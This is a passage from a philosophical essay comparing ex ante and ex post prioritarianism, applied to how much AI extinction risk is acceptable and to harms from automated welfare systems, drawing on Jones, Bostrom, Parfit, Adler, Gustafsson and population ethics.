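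How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If utility is logarithmic, the ratio rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the planner accepts a one in three chance of human extinction. If Jones's γ is 2, the ratio rises much faster, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a total risk of 4 per cent. Doubling the yearly risk to 2 per cent lowers the target ratio to five, which is below the starting ratio, so the planner never switches the system on. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up" and offers the model to show which assumptions matter.

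His γ describes how much an extra dollar is worth to the person who gets it, which is different from priority for the worse off. But his planner formally resembles an ex post prioritarian, since both apply a curve to what people get in each outcome before averaging.

The resemblance ends when AI lengthens lives. In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, and at γ = 2 the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth. If AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29 per cent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". His curve applies to consumption within a year, while extra years add up, apart from a discount for the distant future. An ex post prioritarian who measures lifetimes would apply her curve to the years too, and would give the second century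 of a life much less weight than the first. Jones's planner also counts people born later, whom this comparison leaves out.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, and a far larger possible gain. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate a person would live about 1,400 more years. A risk x of immediate death for everyone is then worth taking if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

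He does not recommend launching at a 97 per cent risk. Most of his models allow for waiting while safety research reduces the danger, and in these the best course is usually to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, because it leaves out future generations and the ways a pause could go wrong. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

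Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success, and many of them cannot wait. Jones likewise expects people with low consumption to be more willing to gamble. This reverses the usual view that concern for disadvantaged people counts against betting on advanced AI. But Bostrom decides who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence, so his argument is close to an ex ante one. An ex post prioritarian also has to consider how people would fare if superintelligence killed them, in which case children would be the worst off.

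Bostrom considers a view that favours the young, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This view shrinks the benefits of success and makes the best launch date much later. Bostrom thinks it is tempting only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He adds that even in present conditions, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is a good answer to someone who says later years are worth little to the person living them, but an ex post prioritarian can agree that the years from 70 to 1,400 would be wonderful and still hold that they matter less, morally, than a child's chance to reach 20.

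The two versions differ much more with Bostrom's numbers. With the same four age groups and a prize of 1,400 further years, an ex ante prioritarian accepts a risk of up to about 96 per cent whether γ is 1 or 2. An ex post prioritarian accepts up to 69 per cent at γ = 1 and 16 per cent at γ = 2. At a 50 per cent risk, people in all four groups could expect more than 700 years of life, so ex ante Pareto would clearly favour going ahead.

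Many people will doubt the argument by this point, and the mistake may be the assumption that a person's good is proportional to her years. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for playing. If the people who would refuse are right about their own interests, expected years overstate how good the AI gamble is for each of them. A count of years leaves out this caution about risk, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve's numbers for Anandi included.

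An ex ante prioritarian can correct for this by measuring each person's prospects with a curve of their own, as discussed earlier under Bernoulli's hypothesis. The size of the correction depends heavily on the curve. Bostrom uses a mild one from health economics, with a curvature of 0.26. If we treat 40 and 1,400 as definite numbers of years, it lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 per cent. If a person's good were the logarithm of her lifetime years, the ex ante limit in the illustrative gamble with everyone aged 40 would fall from 20 to 14.5 per cent, the same limit the ex post version gives at γ = 1. A good part of the apparent case for ex post caution about AI may therefore be a case for measuring people's own interests better.

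### Must prioritarians choose for Anandi at all?

Some replies to Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to keep priority for outcomes while avoiding the verdict about Anandi. One reply is that prioritarianism is for settling conflicts between people, so it does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) defends prioritarianism as a plausible response to the separateness of persons. Porter grants that it may disregard the unity of the individual, but denies that this straightforwardly counts against it as a view about distributive justice. A doctor choosing for Anandi is not distributing anything between people, and could do what is best for her.

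This reply works for Anandi but is hard to apply to AI. If eight billion people of 40 all faced the illustrative gamble, their interests would not conflict, and we should accept any risk below 20 per cent. If we add one child of 5, who loses by the gamble, there is a conflict. If the ex post rule then applies, the acceptable risk drops to about 14.5 per cent because of one person in eight billion. A defender could give the ex post rule more weight as conflicts become more serious, but she would need to say how.

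Parfit, like Rabinowicz, accepts the ex post verdict even for one person. He imagines a doctor treating Dick, who is unconscious and may become either very severely or slightly disabled. Partly curing the severe condition would give Dick a slightly smaller expected benefit than fully curing the mild one. Parfit thinks the doctor should still choose the treatment for the severe condition, because people deciding for someone whose preferences they don't know should be more cautious than he might be for himself. If Dick is awake and wants the other treatment, the doctor should respect his choice, because prioritarians can also value autonomy.

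The reasoning about Dick supports caution about AI more strongly than caution about Anandi, because we can usually ask Anandi what she wants. Anyone who takes a risk of human extinction decides for billions of others, including children too young to have a considered view. But an ex ante prioritarian could adopt the same rule about deciding for others without giving special weight to bad outcomes in her ranking.

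Parfit also argues that the principle behind the ex ante version is biased from the start. Asking what is expectably better for each person means asking what each would choose out of self-interest, given the odds. That question leaves out any moral reason to care more about people who end up badly off, so the answer does too. An ex ante prioritarian will reply that she does care more about the badly off, and objects only to letting this concern override a person's own interests when nobody else benefits.

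Parfit tests intuitions about shared fates by imagining a universe in which everyone will either suffer greatly or be happy, with equal chances. We could either reduce the suffering if it comes or increase the happiness by a slightly larger amount if that comes. He thinks we should reduce the suffering, even though there would be no inequality either way. Voorhoeve answers that relieving suffering may matter more than adding happiness however well people's lives are going, so the intuition may not reflect priority for the worse off. Parfit doubts this, and gives the example of a climber in pain from the wind on a summit she is thrilled to have reached. Her pain does not seem especially urgent, because she is doing well overall.

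Parfit also compares two hells, one where fifteen people are in agony for a hundred years each and one where a billion people are in agony for a minute each. The second contains slightly more total suffering, but the first seems clearly worse. Egalitarians cannot explain why, because everyone within each hell is equally badly off. This is a good argument for prioritarianism, but it does not favor the ex post version over the ex ante one, because neither hell involves uncertainty and both versions rank them the same way.

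### Parfit's hybrid

Parfit's third reply gives priority to both outcomes and prospects. On his revised principle, we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are, or the worse off they can expect to be. He uses it to explain why choosing for one person can differ from choosing between two people.

Jack is 40 and needs treatment. The doctor can make sure that he lives to 70, or give him an even chance of living to 90 or 60. Parfit supposes that the possible gain slightly outweighs the possible loss, so the doctor may take the chance. In a second case, Jack and Jill both need treatment. The doctor can make sure that both live to 70, or take an even chance between Jack living to 60 with Jill living to 70, and Jill living to 90 with Jack living to 70. A pure ex post prioritarian sees the same possible gain and loss in both cases and gives the same answer. Parfit notes that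 the first gamble raises Jack's life expectancy to 75, while the second lowers it to 65 and raises Jill's to 80. Since the second gamble gives its expected benefits to the person with the better prospects, the case for it is weaker, and it may be wrong.

The hybrid also supports tossing a coin when the doctor can save only one of two similar patients, because the coin gives both the same life expectancy. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also defend a mixture. They think what matters is a combination of a person's final and expected well-being, but that it should be distributed in an egalitarian way.

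Parfit does not say how much weight prospects should get. He gives a definite rule only for cases in which the outcomes are equally good and the total expected benefit is the same, so the rule cannot settle the AI gamble, where the total changes. A simple alternative is to take a weighted average of the ex ante and ex post scores. With the square-root function, this average favours giving Anandi the riskier treatment if prospects get at least a quarter of the weight. In the AI gamble with a 15 per cent risk and γ = 1, the average favours accepting if prospects get at least about 11 per cent of the weight when everyone is 40, or about 87 per cent with the four age groups. Someone who weighted prospects and outcomes equally would therefore accept the gamble if everyone were 40 but refuse it if the population included children.

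## Why apply priority to how lives turn out?

Parfit's objection about Tom and Ted contains the main idea behind the ex post version. Someone who knows that one of two people is badly off should act on that knowledge, even if she does not know which one it is.

### Choosing what is worse either way

An ex ante prioritarian sometimes chooses an option that is certain to bring about an outcome she ranks below that of the alternative. She does this when she prefers the coin toss between Carlie and Dave to a sure 45 years each. She also does it when she prefers software that wrongs 114,000 claimants at random to software that wrongs 100,000 on a known list. The random software is certain to bring about the lower-ranked outcome because it will have more victims, whoever they turn out to be.

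Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, a book on how governments should regulate fatal risks, argues that nobody who judges choices by their consequences can accept this. Suppose a decision-maker knows exactly what each of two policies would bring about, and the first policy's outcome is better. She should choose the first. Now suppose she no longer knows the details but is still certain that the first outcome is better. She still knows the fact that justified her choice, so Adler thinks it would be arbitrary for the missing details to change her mind. He needs only a weak form of state dominance, which applies when every possible outcome of one policy is better than every possible outcome of the other. The choice between 45 years each and the coin toss meets this condition.

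The argument has less force against someone who does not judge choices by outcomes alone. An ex ante prioritarian who wants to justify her choice to each person can truthfully tell both Carlie and Dave, before the coin lands, that the toss is the better prospect.

### Would the justification survive full information?

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, challenge this kind of justification. They begin with a 2009 decision by an official US task force, which judged that routine breast cancer screening had slightly higher expected costs than benefits for each woman in her forties, and recommended against it. But screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

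In their own, simpler example, Adam and Bill are ten years old and about to go blind. A stranger called Teresa can treat both with one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second gives one boy full sight (1) and leaves the other severely impaired (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get full sight. Each boy's expected utility is 0.825 with the second medicine, so it is the better prospect for both. As in Anandi's case, these utilities already account for any caution that a sensible guardian would show on a boy's behalf.

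Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which boy would do badly, she should choose the first medicine. A prioritarian using the Atkinson function agrees if γ is above about 1.33. Teresa does not know which boy it is, and both boys' guardians, who know no more than she does, recommend the second medicine. But a guardian's advice is valuable because it reveals what is good for the child, and a better-informed guardian would reveal it more accurately. If both guardians knew everything, one would object to the second medicine, and Teresa would side with him. She cannot tell which guardian would object, but she would choose the first medicine in either case.

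Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend the Principle of Full Information, concluding that someone who would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should rank them that way now. This conflicts with ex ante prioritarianism. An ex ante prioritarian with γ above 1.33 chooses the second medicine when they don't know which boy will do badly, but would switch to the first on learning which boy it was, whichever it turned out to be. A utilitarian faces no such conflict, because they would choose the second medicine whichever boy did badly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the principle still leaves room for concern about the fairness of a lottery that gives people equal chances.

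To test the principle on present AI harms, suppose that automating a benefits system will wrong exactly 100,000 of 10 million claimants, reducing each victim's good years of life from 40 to 30. The other claimants will gain a little from faster payments. If nobody knows who the victims will be, automation improves every claimant's prospects as long as the others each gain at least 37 days of good life. An ex post prioritarian requires a gain of 43 days at γ = 1 and 49 days at γ = 2.

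If the gain is 40 days, a prioritarian with γ = 1 who had the list of victims would refuse to automate, whoever was on it, so the principle implies that she should refuse now. This is a good argument, but it affects only a narrow range of gains and depends on the number of victims being fixed. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that a single bug will wrong all 10 million, a fully informed agency would automate if there were no bug and refuse if there were one, so the principle would not settle the matter.

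The same limit applies to extinction. In the gamble where AI either gives everyone ten more years or kills everyone, full information would reveal either that everyone gains or that everyone loses. Both kinds of prioritarian would go ahead in the first case and refuse in the second, even if people's ages differ. The principle therefore does not favour the ex post version here, although the two versions differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument implies nothing about cases in which everyone's fates are perfectly correlated.

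Critics of the focus on extinction cannot use the principle to show that a government should repair its welfare software instead of funding safety research that lowers the risk by 1 in a million. The principle applies only if a fully informed government would make the same choice in every state that has any probability. Such a government would almost certainly learn that the research makes no difference, and would repair the software, but in one state in a million the research saves everyone. Near certainty is not enough, just as a building needs a fire extinguisher even if it will almost certainly never catch fire.

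### Right at every step, wrong as a plan

The main attraction of the ex ante version is that, in a single choice, it never recommends an option when another would give everyone a better prospect. Gustafsson (2021) argues in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that this does not hold for sequences of choices.

In Gustafsson's Case Two, a fair coin lands before the decision-maker chooses whether to leave Alice and Bob at 1 each or to take δ from one and give δ + ε to the other. The coin determines who would gain. Gustafsson shows that the problem arises for every priority function if the numbers are chosen suitably. With the square root as the priority function, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 are suitable, and the transfer leaves one person at 1.6 and the other at 0.5.

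Suppose the coin has landed and the transfer would favour Alice. Nothing is uncertain any more. Making the transfer scores √1.6 + √0.5 = 1.972, and leaving things alone scores 2, so the decision-maker leaves things alone. If the coin had favoured Bob, the sums would have been the same and so would her choice. Before the coin lands, however, the possible plans look like this:

| Plan | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Ex ante score |
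|---|---|---|---|
| Never transfer | 1 | 1 | 2.000 |
| Transfer only if it favours Alice | 1.3 | 0.75 | 2.006 |
| Transfer only if it favours Bob | 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.006 |
| Always transfer | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.049 |

An ex ante prioritarian follows the plan in the top row, even though she ranks it last. Always transferring would give both Alice and Bob an expectation of 1.05 instead of 1.

Ex post prioritarians make no transfers after the toss either, since those choices involve no uncertainty. But they also reject the transfers before the toss, by the same scores of 1.972 against 2, so they do not change their minds. Gustafsson sees no good reason to care about everyone's expectations in a single choice but not in a plan, and concludes that the standard argument for ex ante over ex post prioritarianism fails.

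One might object that the best plan is not available, because the decision-maker can predict that she will not carry it out. Gustafsson replies that the only reason she will not carry it out is that she follows the theory being assessed. Before the toss, an ex ante prioritarian would even give up almost 0.05 of each person's well-being to stop herself from later doing what she will then think right. Case Two gives her no way to do this, though governments can sometimes bind themselves by passing a law.

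Gustafsson's result matters less where people gain or lose together. If only Anandi's interests are at stake, or if in each state everyone has the same number of good years, the ex ante version amounts to maximising one expectation, so the choices it recommends in advance are also the ones it recommends at each step. Differences in age change this only slightly. Suppose that a safety test will probably lead a company to shelve an AI system for good, but has a small chance of indicating an extinction risk near 17 per cent. With the four age groups and the ten-year prize used earlier, an ex ante prioritarian at γ = 1 would accept any risk below 17.0 per cent when planning before the test, and any risk below 16.9 per cent after it. So the ex ante version keeps most of its appeal in the extinction gamble, but loses much of it where AI helps some people and harms others.

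### Sticking to the plan

An ex ante prioritarian could avoid the problem by being *resolute*, which means ranking whole plans from one fixed moment and then carrying out the best one. In Case Two, if that moment is before the toss, she always makes the transfer, and Alice and Bob both get the higher expectation.

Gustafsson raises two objections. One is that the choice of moment is arbitrary. The toss comes first only because the example starts there, and a longer version would start earlier. Each agent could use the moment of her first choice, but Alice might choose if the coin lands one way and Bob if it lands the other. If each faces a first choice after the toss, neither makes the transfer, and both end up with the lower expected well-being. If everyone used the beginning of time instead, the theory would need to assign an expected well-being to people who might never have existed. Gustafsson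 doubts that they have one, although he mentions a proposal to count non-existence as zero.

Gustafsson also objects that a resolute ex ante prioritarian sometimes gives no priority to the worse off. When the transfer would favour Alice, the prioritarian raises Alice from 1 to 1.6 instead of keeping Bob from falling to 0.5, even though she knows exactly who will gain and who will lose. With a different ε, Alice's gain could be almost the same size as Bob's loss, and the resolute plan would still favour Alice. Gustafsson sees no reason why expectations from before the toss should matter once everybody knows how the coin landed.

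Ex ante views must also explain, as Stefánsson had to with the kidney, why nobody should toss the coin again once there is a loser. According to *Assessing risky social situations*, the economists Epstein and Segal answered in 1992 that decisions can depend on the past, and that expectations should be calculated only at the relevant time. That answers the question about the second toss, but it raises Gustafsson's question of which time is relevant.

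This question would come up at many points in AI policy, because developers and governments test systems, learn something about whom they harm, and decide again. Suppose a government is planning its spending in January. Faulty files will lead its software to wrong 100,000 of 10 million claimants in June, and each of them will fall from 40 good years to 30. The government can pay either to correct the files or for AI safety research. Nobody yet knows which files are faulty, so an ex ante prioritarian at γ = 1 gives the harm a weight of about 25,000. If she gives the research a weight of 27,000 on the same scale, she plans to fund it.

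In May an audit produces the names. The ex ante prioritarian now gives the harm a weight of 28,800, so she moves the money to correcting the files, although she knew in January that the audit would produce 100,000 names. An ex post prioritarian gives the harm that weight in both months, so learning the names does not change her decision. The ex ante prioritarian could stick to the January plan, but she would have to explain to the claimants why she is following her January weights instead of her May weights.

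Such reversals happen only when the two causes are fairly close in weight, here within about 15 per cent. An ex ante prioritarian who budgets in stages will therefore tend to shift from prevention towards rescue, and she could have predicted the direction of that shift.

### Adler's assessment

Adler regards the ex post version as decisively better than its two rivals, and had already concluded that it was better than ex ante approaches in his 2006 article with Sanchirico. He objects that the ex ante version conflicts with expected utility theory, but he does not rely on this objection, since many philosophers reject that theory. He considers the violation of dominance far more serious. He supports dominance with the maxim that you should do what you know a fully informed adviser with your aims would recommend, which is much like Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle.

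Adler is less troubled by the ex post version's violation of ex ante Pareto. The Pareto principle for outcomes is hard to deny, because if one outcome is better for everyone, nobody has a complaint against it. Adler thinks the principle for prospects only looks like a simple extension of this one, because uncertainty "infects" it. The principle for prospects can require a decision-maker to treat two policies as equally good when she is certain that some people will be worse off under one of them.

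His example involves three people, Ariella, Brianna and Caleb. One policy gives each of them 50 for sure. The other gives one of them 70, one 50 and one 30, and chance decides between three arrangements so that each person's expected level is 50. Ex ante Pareto implies that the policies are equally good. But every prioritarian thinks that 50 each is better than 70, 50 and 30 in any order. A prioritarian with γ = 1 would still choose the sure policy if it gave each person only 47.2, and one with γ = 2 would if it gave 44.4. They don't know who would lose, but they know that the loser's loss would matter more than the winner's gain.

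This works less well when everyone rises or falls together, because there are no losers to weigh against winners. For these cases Adler offers a different example. Suppose everyone can either have 50 for sure or take a gamble that will almost certainly leave them all at 10 but has a tiny chance of leaving them all at some enormous level. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, ex ante Pareto favours the gamble whenever the enormous level is above 40,010.

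Many people will share Adler's reluctance to gamble. At γ = 2 an ex post prioritarian refuses the gamble, however large the prize, if the chance of falling to 10 is above 20 per cent. But we learn less from this example than from the one with three people, because here nobody knows that the gamble will turn out worse. Some of the reluctance may come from doubt that any life could contain so much good.

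Adler admits that most theorists in his field would probably disagree with him about ex ante Pareto. He also grants that the ex ante version has practical merits. Like the ex post version, it lets an analyst evaluate a safety rule using each person's risks, without estimating how those risks are linked or including people the rule does not affect. Both versions also favour the young more than utilitarianism does.

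Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism differ in how they value a cut in someone's risk of dying this year. The ex post value does not depend on how high the risk already is, while the ex ante value is greater for people in greater danger. For a woman of 40 who would otherwise reach 80, the ex post value at γ = 1 is 0.69 per unit of risk. The ex ante value is 1 if she is almost sure to die, 0.67 if her chances are even, and 0.5 if she is almost sure to live. Nearly everyone threatened by a small extinction risk is almost sure to survive the year, so the ex ante version gives them the least weight per unit of risk.

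EEDE prioritarians satisfy dominance, so Adler needs a different argument against them. As in the case of Robinson and Friday, an EEDE prioritarian may reverse her ranking of two policies when there is a change in the well-being of someone neither policy affects, whom Adler calls Ernie. A fully informed adviser who ranks outcomes as a prioritarian would ignore Ernie, so the adviser could not agree with both of her rankings. This is a weaker use of the maxim than before, because Teresa knows which medicine her adviser would recommend, while the EEDE prioritarian knows only that her adviser would reject one of her two rankings, and in practice she faces only one of the choices.

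### Judging by what actually happens

Unlike ex post prioritarians, factualists leave probabilities out of the ranking of choices. The philosopher Nils Holtug defended a prioritarian form of this view in 2019. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that one choice is better than another if the outcome it will in fact lead to is better on the prioritarian ranking. In Teresa's case, the first medicine is the better choice because its actual outcome will be better whichever boy would have done badly. Similarly, the better welfare system is the one where the harm to its actual victims counts for less, whether or not anyone could have identified them beforehand.

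Extinction risk is harder for factualists to deal with. Suppose again that safety research has a 1 in a million chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. In every other case, repairing the welfare software would have been better. A factualist must therefore think funding the research is almost certainly the worse choice, just as fitting lifeboats is the worse choice on a ship that never sinks. If nobody dies, she will not know whether the research prevented a catastrophe or there was none to prevent.

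Holtug answers that working out which choice is better is a separate task from deciding what to do. For that, people should adopt the decision procedure that would best bring about outcomes that are high on the prioritarian ranking. This procedure may sometimes require them to maximise expected prioritarian value, as ex post prioritarians do, but only as a means of getting better actual results.

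This is workable for present harms, because governments run many automated systems and can compare procedures by counting how many people each one wrongs. They cannot compare procedures for avoiding extinction this way. If AI is not going to kill everyone, the procedure with the best actual results spends nothing on preventing it. If AI will kill everyone unless someone prevents it, the best procedure may spend a great deal. Someone who does not know which of these is true has to weigh the procedures by the probability of each possibility, which brings back the problem that factualism had set aside.

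The factualist also has to decide which number to average. As Alexandrie pointed out, many ways of assigning numbers to outcomes give the same prioritarian ranking. In the gamble where everyone is 40, she would accept an extinction risk of up to 14.5 per cent if her procedure averaged the prioritarian sum at γ = 1, and up to 20 per cent if it averaged the equally distributed equivalent.

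## What does extinction add to the deaths of people now alive?

The break-even numbers are based only on the eight billion deaths that extinction would cause. But everyone would also die together, and nobody would be born afterwards. Most versions of prioritarianism give no weight to the deaths happening together, and some give far more weight to the absence of future people than to the deaths.

### Dying together

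Suppose everyone is 40 and would otherwise live to 80. In one case, scattered accidents will kill exactly 800,000 people tomorrow, and nobody knows who they will be. In the other, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight billion people will die tomorrow. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is 800,000 and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

Ex ante and ex post prioritarians are both indifferent here, as they are in the lottery that would kill 800 New Yorkers, because they consider only each person's own chances and not who else dies.

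At γ = 1, an EEDE prioritarian prefers the risk of extinction to the accidents. She scores each outcome by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. If a fraction f of people die, that level is 80 × 2^(−f) years. The accidents kill 1/10,000 of people for certain, which lowers the score by about 0.0055 years. The catastrophe would lower it from 80 to 40, but with a probability of only 1/10,000, so the expected loss is 0.0040 years. She would prefer the accidents only if they killed fewer than about 577,000 people.

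Her preference comes from her dislike of inequality. The first deaths create a gap between the dead and the living, and the last deaths close it. At γ = 1, the first death among eight billion lowers her score twice as much as the last.

With the same population as before, a quarter each aged 5, 20, 40 and 60, the scattered deaths weigh 1.8 times as much as the shared risk at γ = 1 and 5.8 times as much at γ = 2. The EEDE break-even number for a 1 in a million cut in extinction risk is about 66,500 people losing five years each at γ = 1, and about 54,700 at γ = 2. Both are much closer to the ex ante numbers (56,000 and 40,000) than to the ex post ones (118,000 and 319,000).

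However, the EEDE preference for shared risks depends on who belongs to the population. If we include 100 billion people who have already died, with 20 good years each, extinction is no longer a fate that everyone shares, because it affects only 8 billion of 108 billion people. With everyone now alive aged 40 and γ = 1, the scattered deaths then weigh only about 3 per cent more than the shared risk, down from 39 per cent. Counting the dead therefore removes almost all of the difference, which is another result of EEDE's failure of separability.

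Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism both ignore how people's risks are linked. Adler counts this as a practical merit, even though the regulations he has in mind include ones for pandemics and natural disasters. Anyone who believes that a death is worse when others die in the same event will see this as a defect, and will need another theory to explain why such deaths are worse.

### Equal risks and large disasters

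The decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that wanting to spread risks equally can conflict with wanting to avoid catastrophes. Suppose two workers have to do a dangerous job. Under one plan, it is certain that the first worker will die and the second will live. Under the other, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying, so there is a 25 per cent chance that both die, a 50 per cent chance that one does and a 25 per cent chance that neither does.

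Someone who looks only at the number of deaths and prefers the equal plan must think that an even chance of no deaths or two deaths is better than one certain death. She therefore favours gambles that make large disasters more likely. An EEDE prioritarian is in this position. If both workers are 40 and could live to 80, she scores the equal plan at 58.3 and the unequal plan at 56.6 when γ = 1.

An ex ante prioritarian also prefers the equal plan, but without favouring disasters. If a single coin toss decided which one worker would die, each would still have a 50 per cent chance of dying, and she would rank that plan equally with the one with independent risks. She avoids Keeney's conflict because she evaluates each worker's risk rather than the number of deaths.

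The single coin toss also shows that the conflict between equity and avoiding catastrophe depends on the risks being independent, since it gives both workers the same chance and never kills two people. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) extended Keeney's result to linked risks and found that the two aims can then be compatible. With AI extinction, though, the risk is roughly equal because one event would kill everyone, so equity and catastrophe come together.

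In *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) study cases in which each person either lives or dies. They find more ways to respect ex ante and ex post aims together in these cases than in general. This is because, if everyone has the same amount to lose, every prioritarian ranks outcomes by the number of survivors. A policy with more survivors in every state also gives people a higher average chance of survival, so the alternative cannot be better for everyone. State dominance and ex ante Pareto therefore never conflict in these cases. The conflict over Carlie and Dave required an option that gave both a middling life, which extinction does not offer. Present AI harms often do allow such options, because a policy can leave many people slightly worse off or a few people much worse off.

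Most people do not seem to think that a disaster is worse when its victims die together. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviews studies of preferences about social risks and finds more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. This agrees with Lipsitch and colleagues' claim that people protect potential victims of unpredictable events less well than victims of predictable ones. The evidence does not show that people are right, but it means that a prioritarian who is indifferent to whether victims die together or separately is not contradicting a widespread intuition.

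Extinction may still add something to the deaths of people now alive. The philosopher David Thorstad opens *High risk, low reward* with Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, because people could recover from the first but not from the second. If we count only people now alive, the second is about 1 per cent worse on both the ex ante and ex post versions, since neither war involves uncertainty.

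In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put similar comparisons to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most did not judge extinction uniquely bad, but more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. This suggests that people who give extinction extra weight do so because of the lost future, not because of how many people die at once.

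### People who would never be born

Prioritarians have no agreed way to count people who would exist in one outcome but not in another. Parfit thought that the Priority View "cannot be applied" to such cases and that they call for other principles. This approach, known as quarantining, keeps the theory simple, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would have to find those other principles before it could use the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of extending the prioritarian formula to cover these cases.

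**Total prioritarianism** adds up g(w) for everyone who ever lives, so each extra life worth living makes the outcome better. With a square-root priority function (γ = 0.5), 100 billion future lives of 80 good years weigh about 43 times as much as the deaths of eight billion 40-year-olds who would have lived to 80.

The drawback is the *Repugnant Conclusion*, Parfit's name for the claim that for any large population with an excellent quality of life, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarians must accept this too, but total prioritarians must also accept the stronger *Super-repugnant Conclusion*, that the larger population can be better even if it has less total well-being. If the value of each life is the square root of its good years, 90 billion people with one good year each are better than 10 billion people with 80 each, even though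 the larger population has 90 billion good years in total and the smaller one has 800 billion.

**Critical-level prioritarianism** counts a life as an improvement only if it is above some level l:

value of an outcome = [g(w₁) − g(l)] + … + [g(w_N) − g(l)]

A prioritarian who uses the Atkinson function with γ of 1 or more needs a positive critical level anyway. Adding a constant to g made no difference in earlier comparisons because the same people existed in every outcome, but when the number of people varies, the constant determines whether an extra life is good or bad. With γ = 2 and no constant, g(w) is −1/w, which is always negative, so every extra life would make the world worse. The critical level cannot be zero because g has no finite value there.

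At γ = 1 with a critical level of 20, each future life of 80 good years adds ln(80/20) = 1.39. A hundred billion of them add about 139 billion. The deaths of eight billion people aged 40 subtract 8 billion × ln 2, or about 5.5 billion, so the lost future weighs 25 times as much as the deaths. The table gives the same ratio for other assumptions:

| Critical level (good years) | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
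|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| 20 | 19 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratios in the row for a critical level of 40 are equal because the gap between 40 and 80 is also what each person now alive would lose. Stronger priority for the worse off makes the lost future weigh more if the critical level is below 40 and less if it is above 40. With the four age groups, the deaths weigh more, so the ratio at γ = 1 and a critical level of 20 falls from 25 to about 13.5.

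Choosing the critical level is therefore as important as choosing γ, and both choices have drawbacks. A low level brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. With a level of 20, a happy life that ends at age 10 makes the world worse, even though the child had reason to be glad of it. With a level above 80, a future full of lives as good as the best ones today would count as a loss, and extinction would be a gain in that respect.

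**Average prioritarianism** divides the sum of g(w) by the number of people who ever live. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but makes the value of the future depend on the past. Suppose again that 100 billion people have already lived, and that 100 billion more will live for 80 good years each unless humanity dies out. If the dead had 20 good years each, then at γ = 1 the lost future weighs about 12 times as much as the deaths of people now aged 40. If the dead had 80 good years each, the lost future weighs nothing. If they had 90, every future person would lower the average, and it would be better in that respect if nobody were born. Parfit made this objection to average utilitarianism, arguing in effect that nobody should have to study ancient Egypt to decide whether to have children.

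**Person-affecting prioritarianism** limits whose well-being counts. One form counts only people who exist in all the outcomes being compared. If the choice is between survival and extinction, those are the people now alive, so the loss of future generations adds nothing and the earlier break-even numbers don't change. Another form counts everyone who actually exists at some time. This form is awkward for extinction because future people count only if humanity survives, so the importance of preventing extinction depends on whether we prevent it.

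The usual argument against ignoring future people is the *non-identity problem*. A woman can conceive a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will be happy. If she does not wait, the first child has no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed. So if an outcome can be worse only by being worse for somebody who exists in it, having the first child is not worse than waiting, which seems wrong. Some prioritarians reply with a wider principle, on which existing can be better for someone than never existing. Waiting would be better for the happy child, so not waiting is worse. On this principle, extinction can be worse than survival because survival would be better for the people who would then be born.

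Many people believe that it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one, a view known as the *Asymmetry*. Some future people will almost certainly have lives not worth living, and on this view happy lives cannot make up for them, so it would be better in that respect if people stopped having children. Prioritarians can accept a weaker form, on which a life at −20 counts against an outcome more than a life at +20 counts for it. The Atkinson function does not work for negative levels, but with g(w) = −e^(−w/40), for example, the miserable life counts about 1.65 times as much. On this weaker form, the future is still worth protecting unless a large share of its people would be miserable.

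### What is the chance of existing worth?

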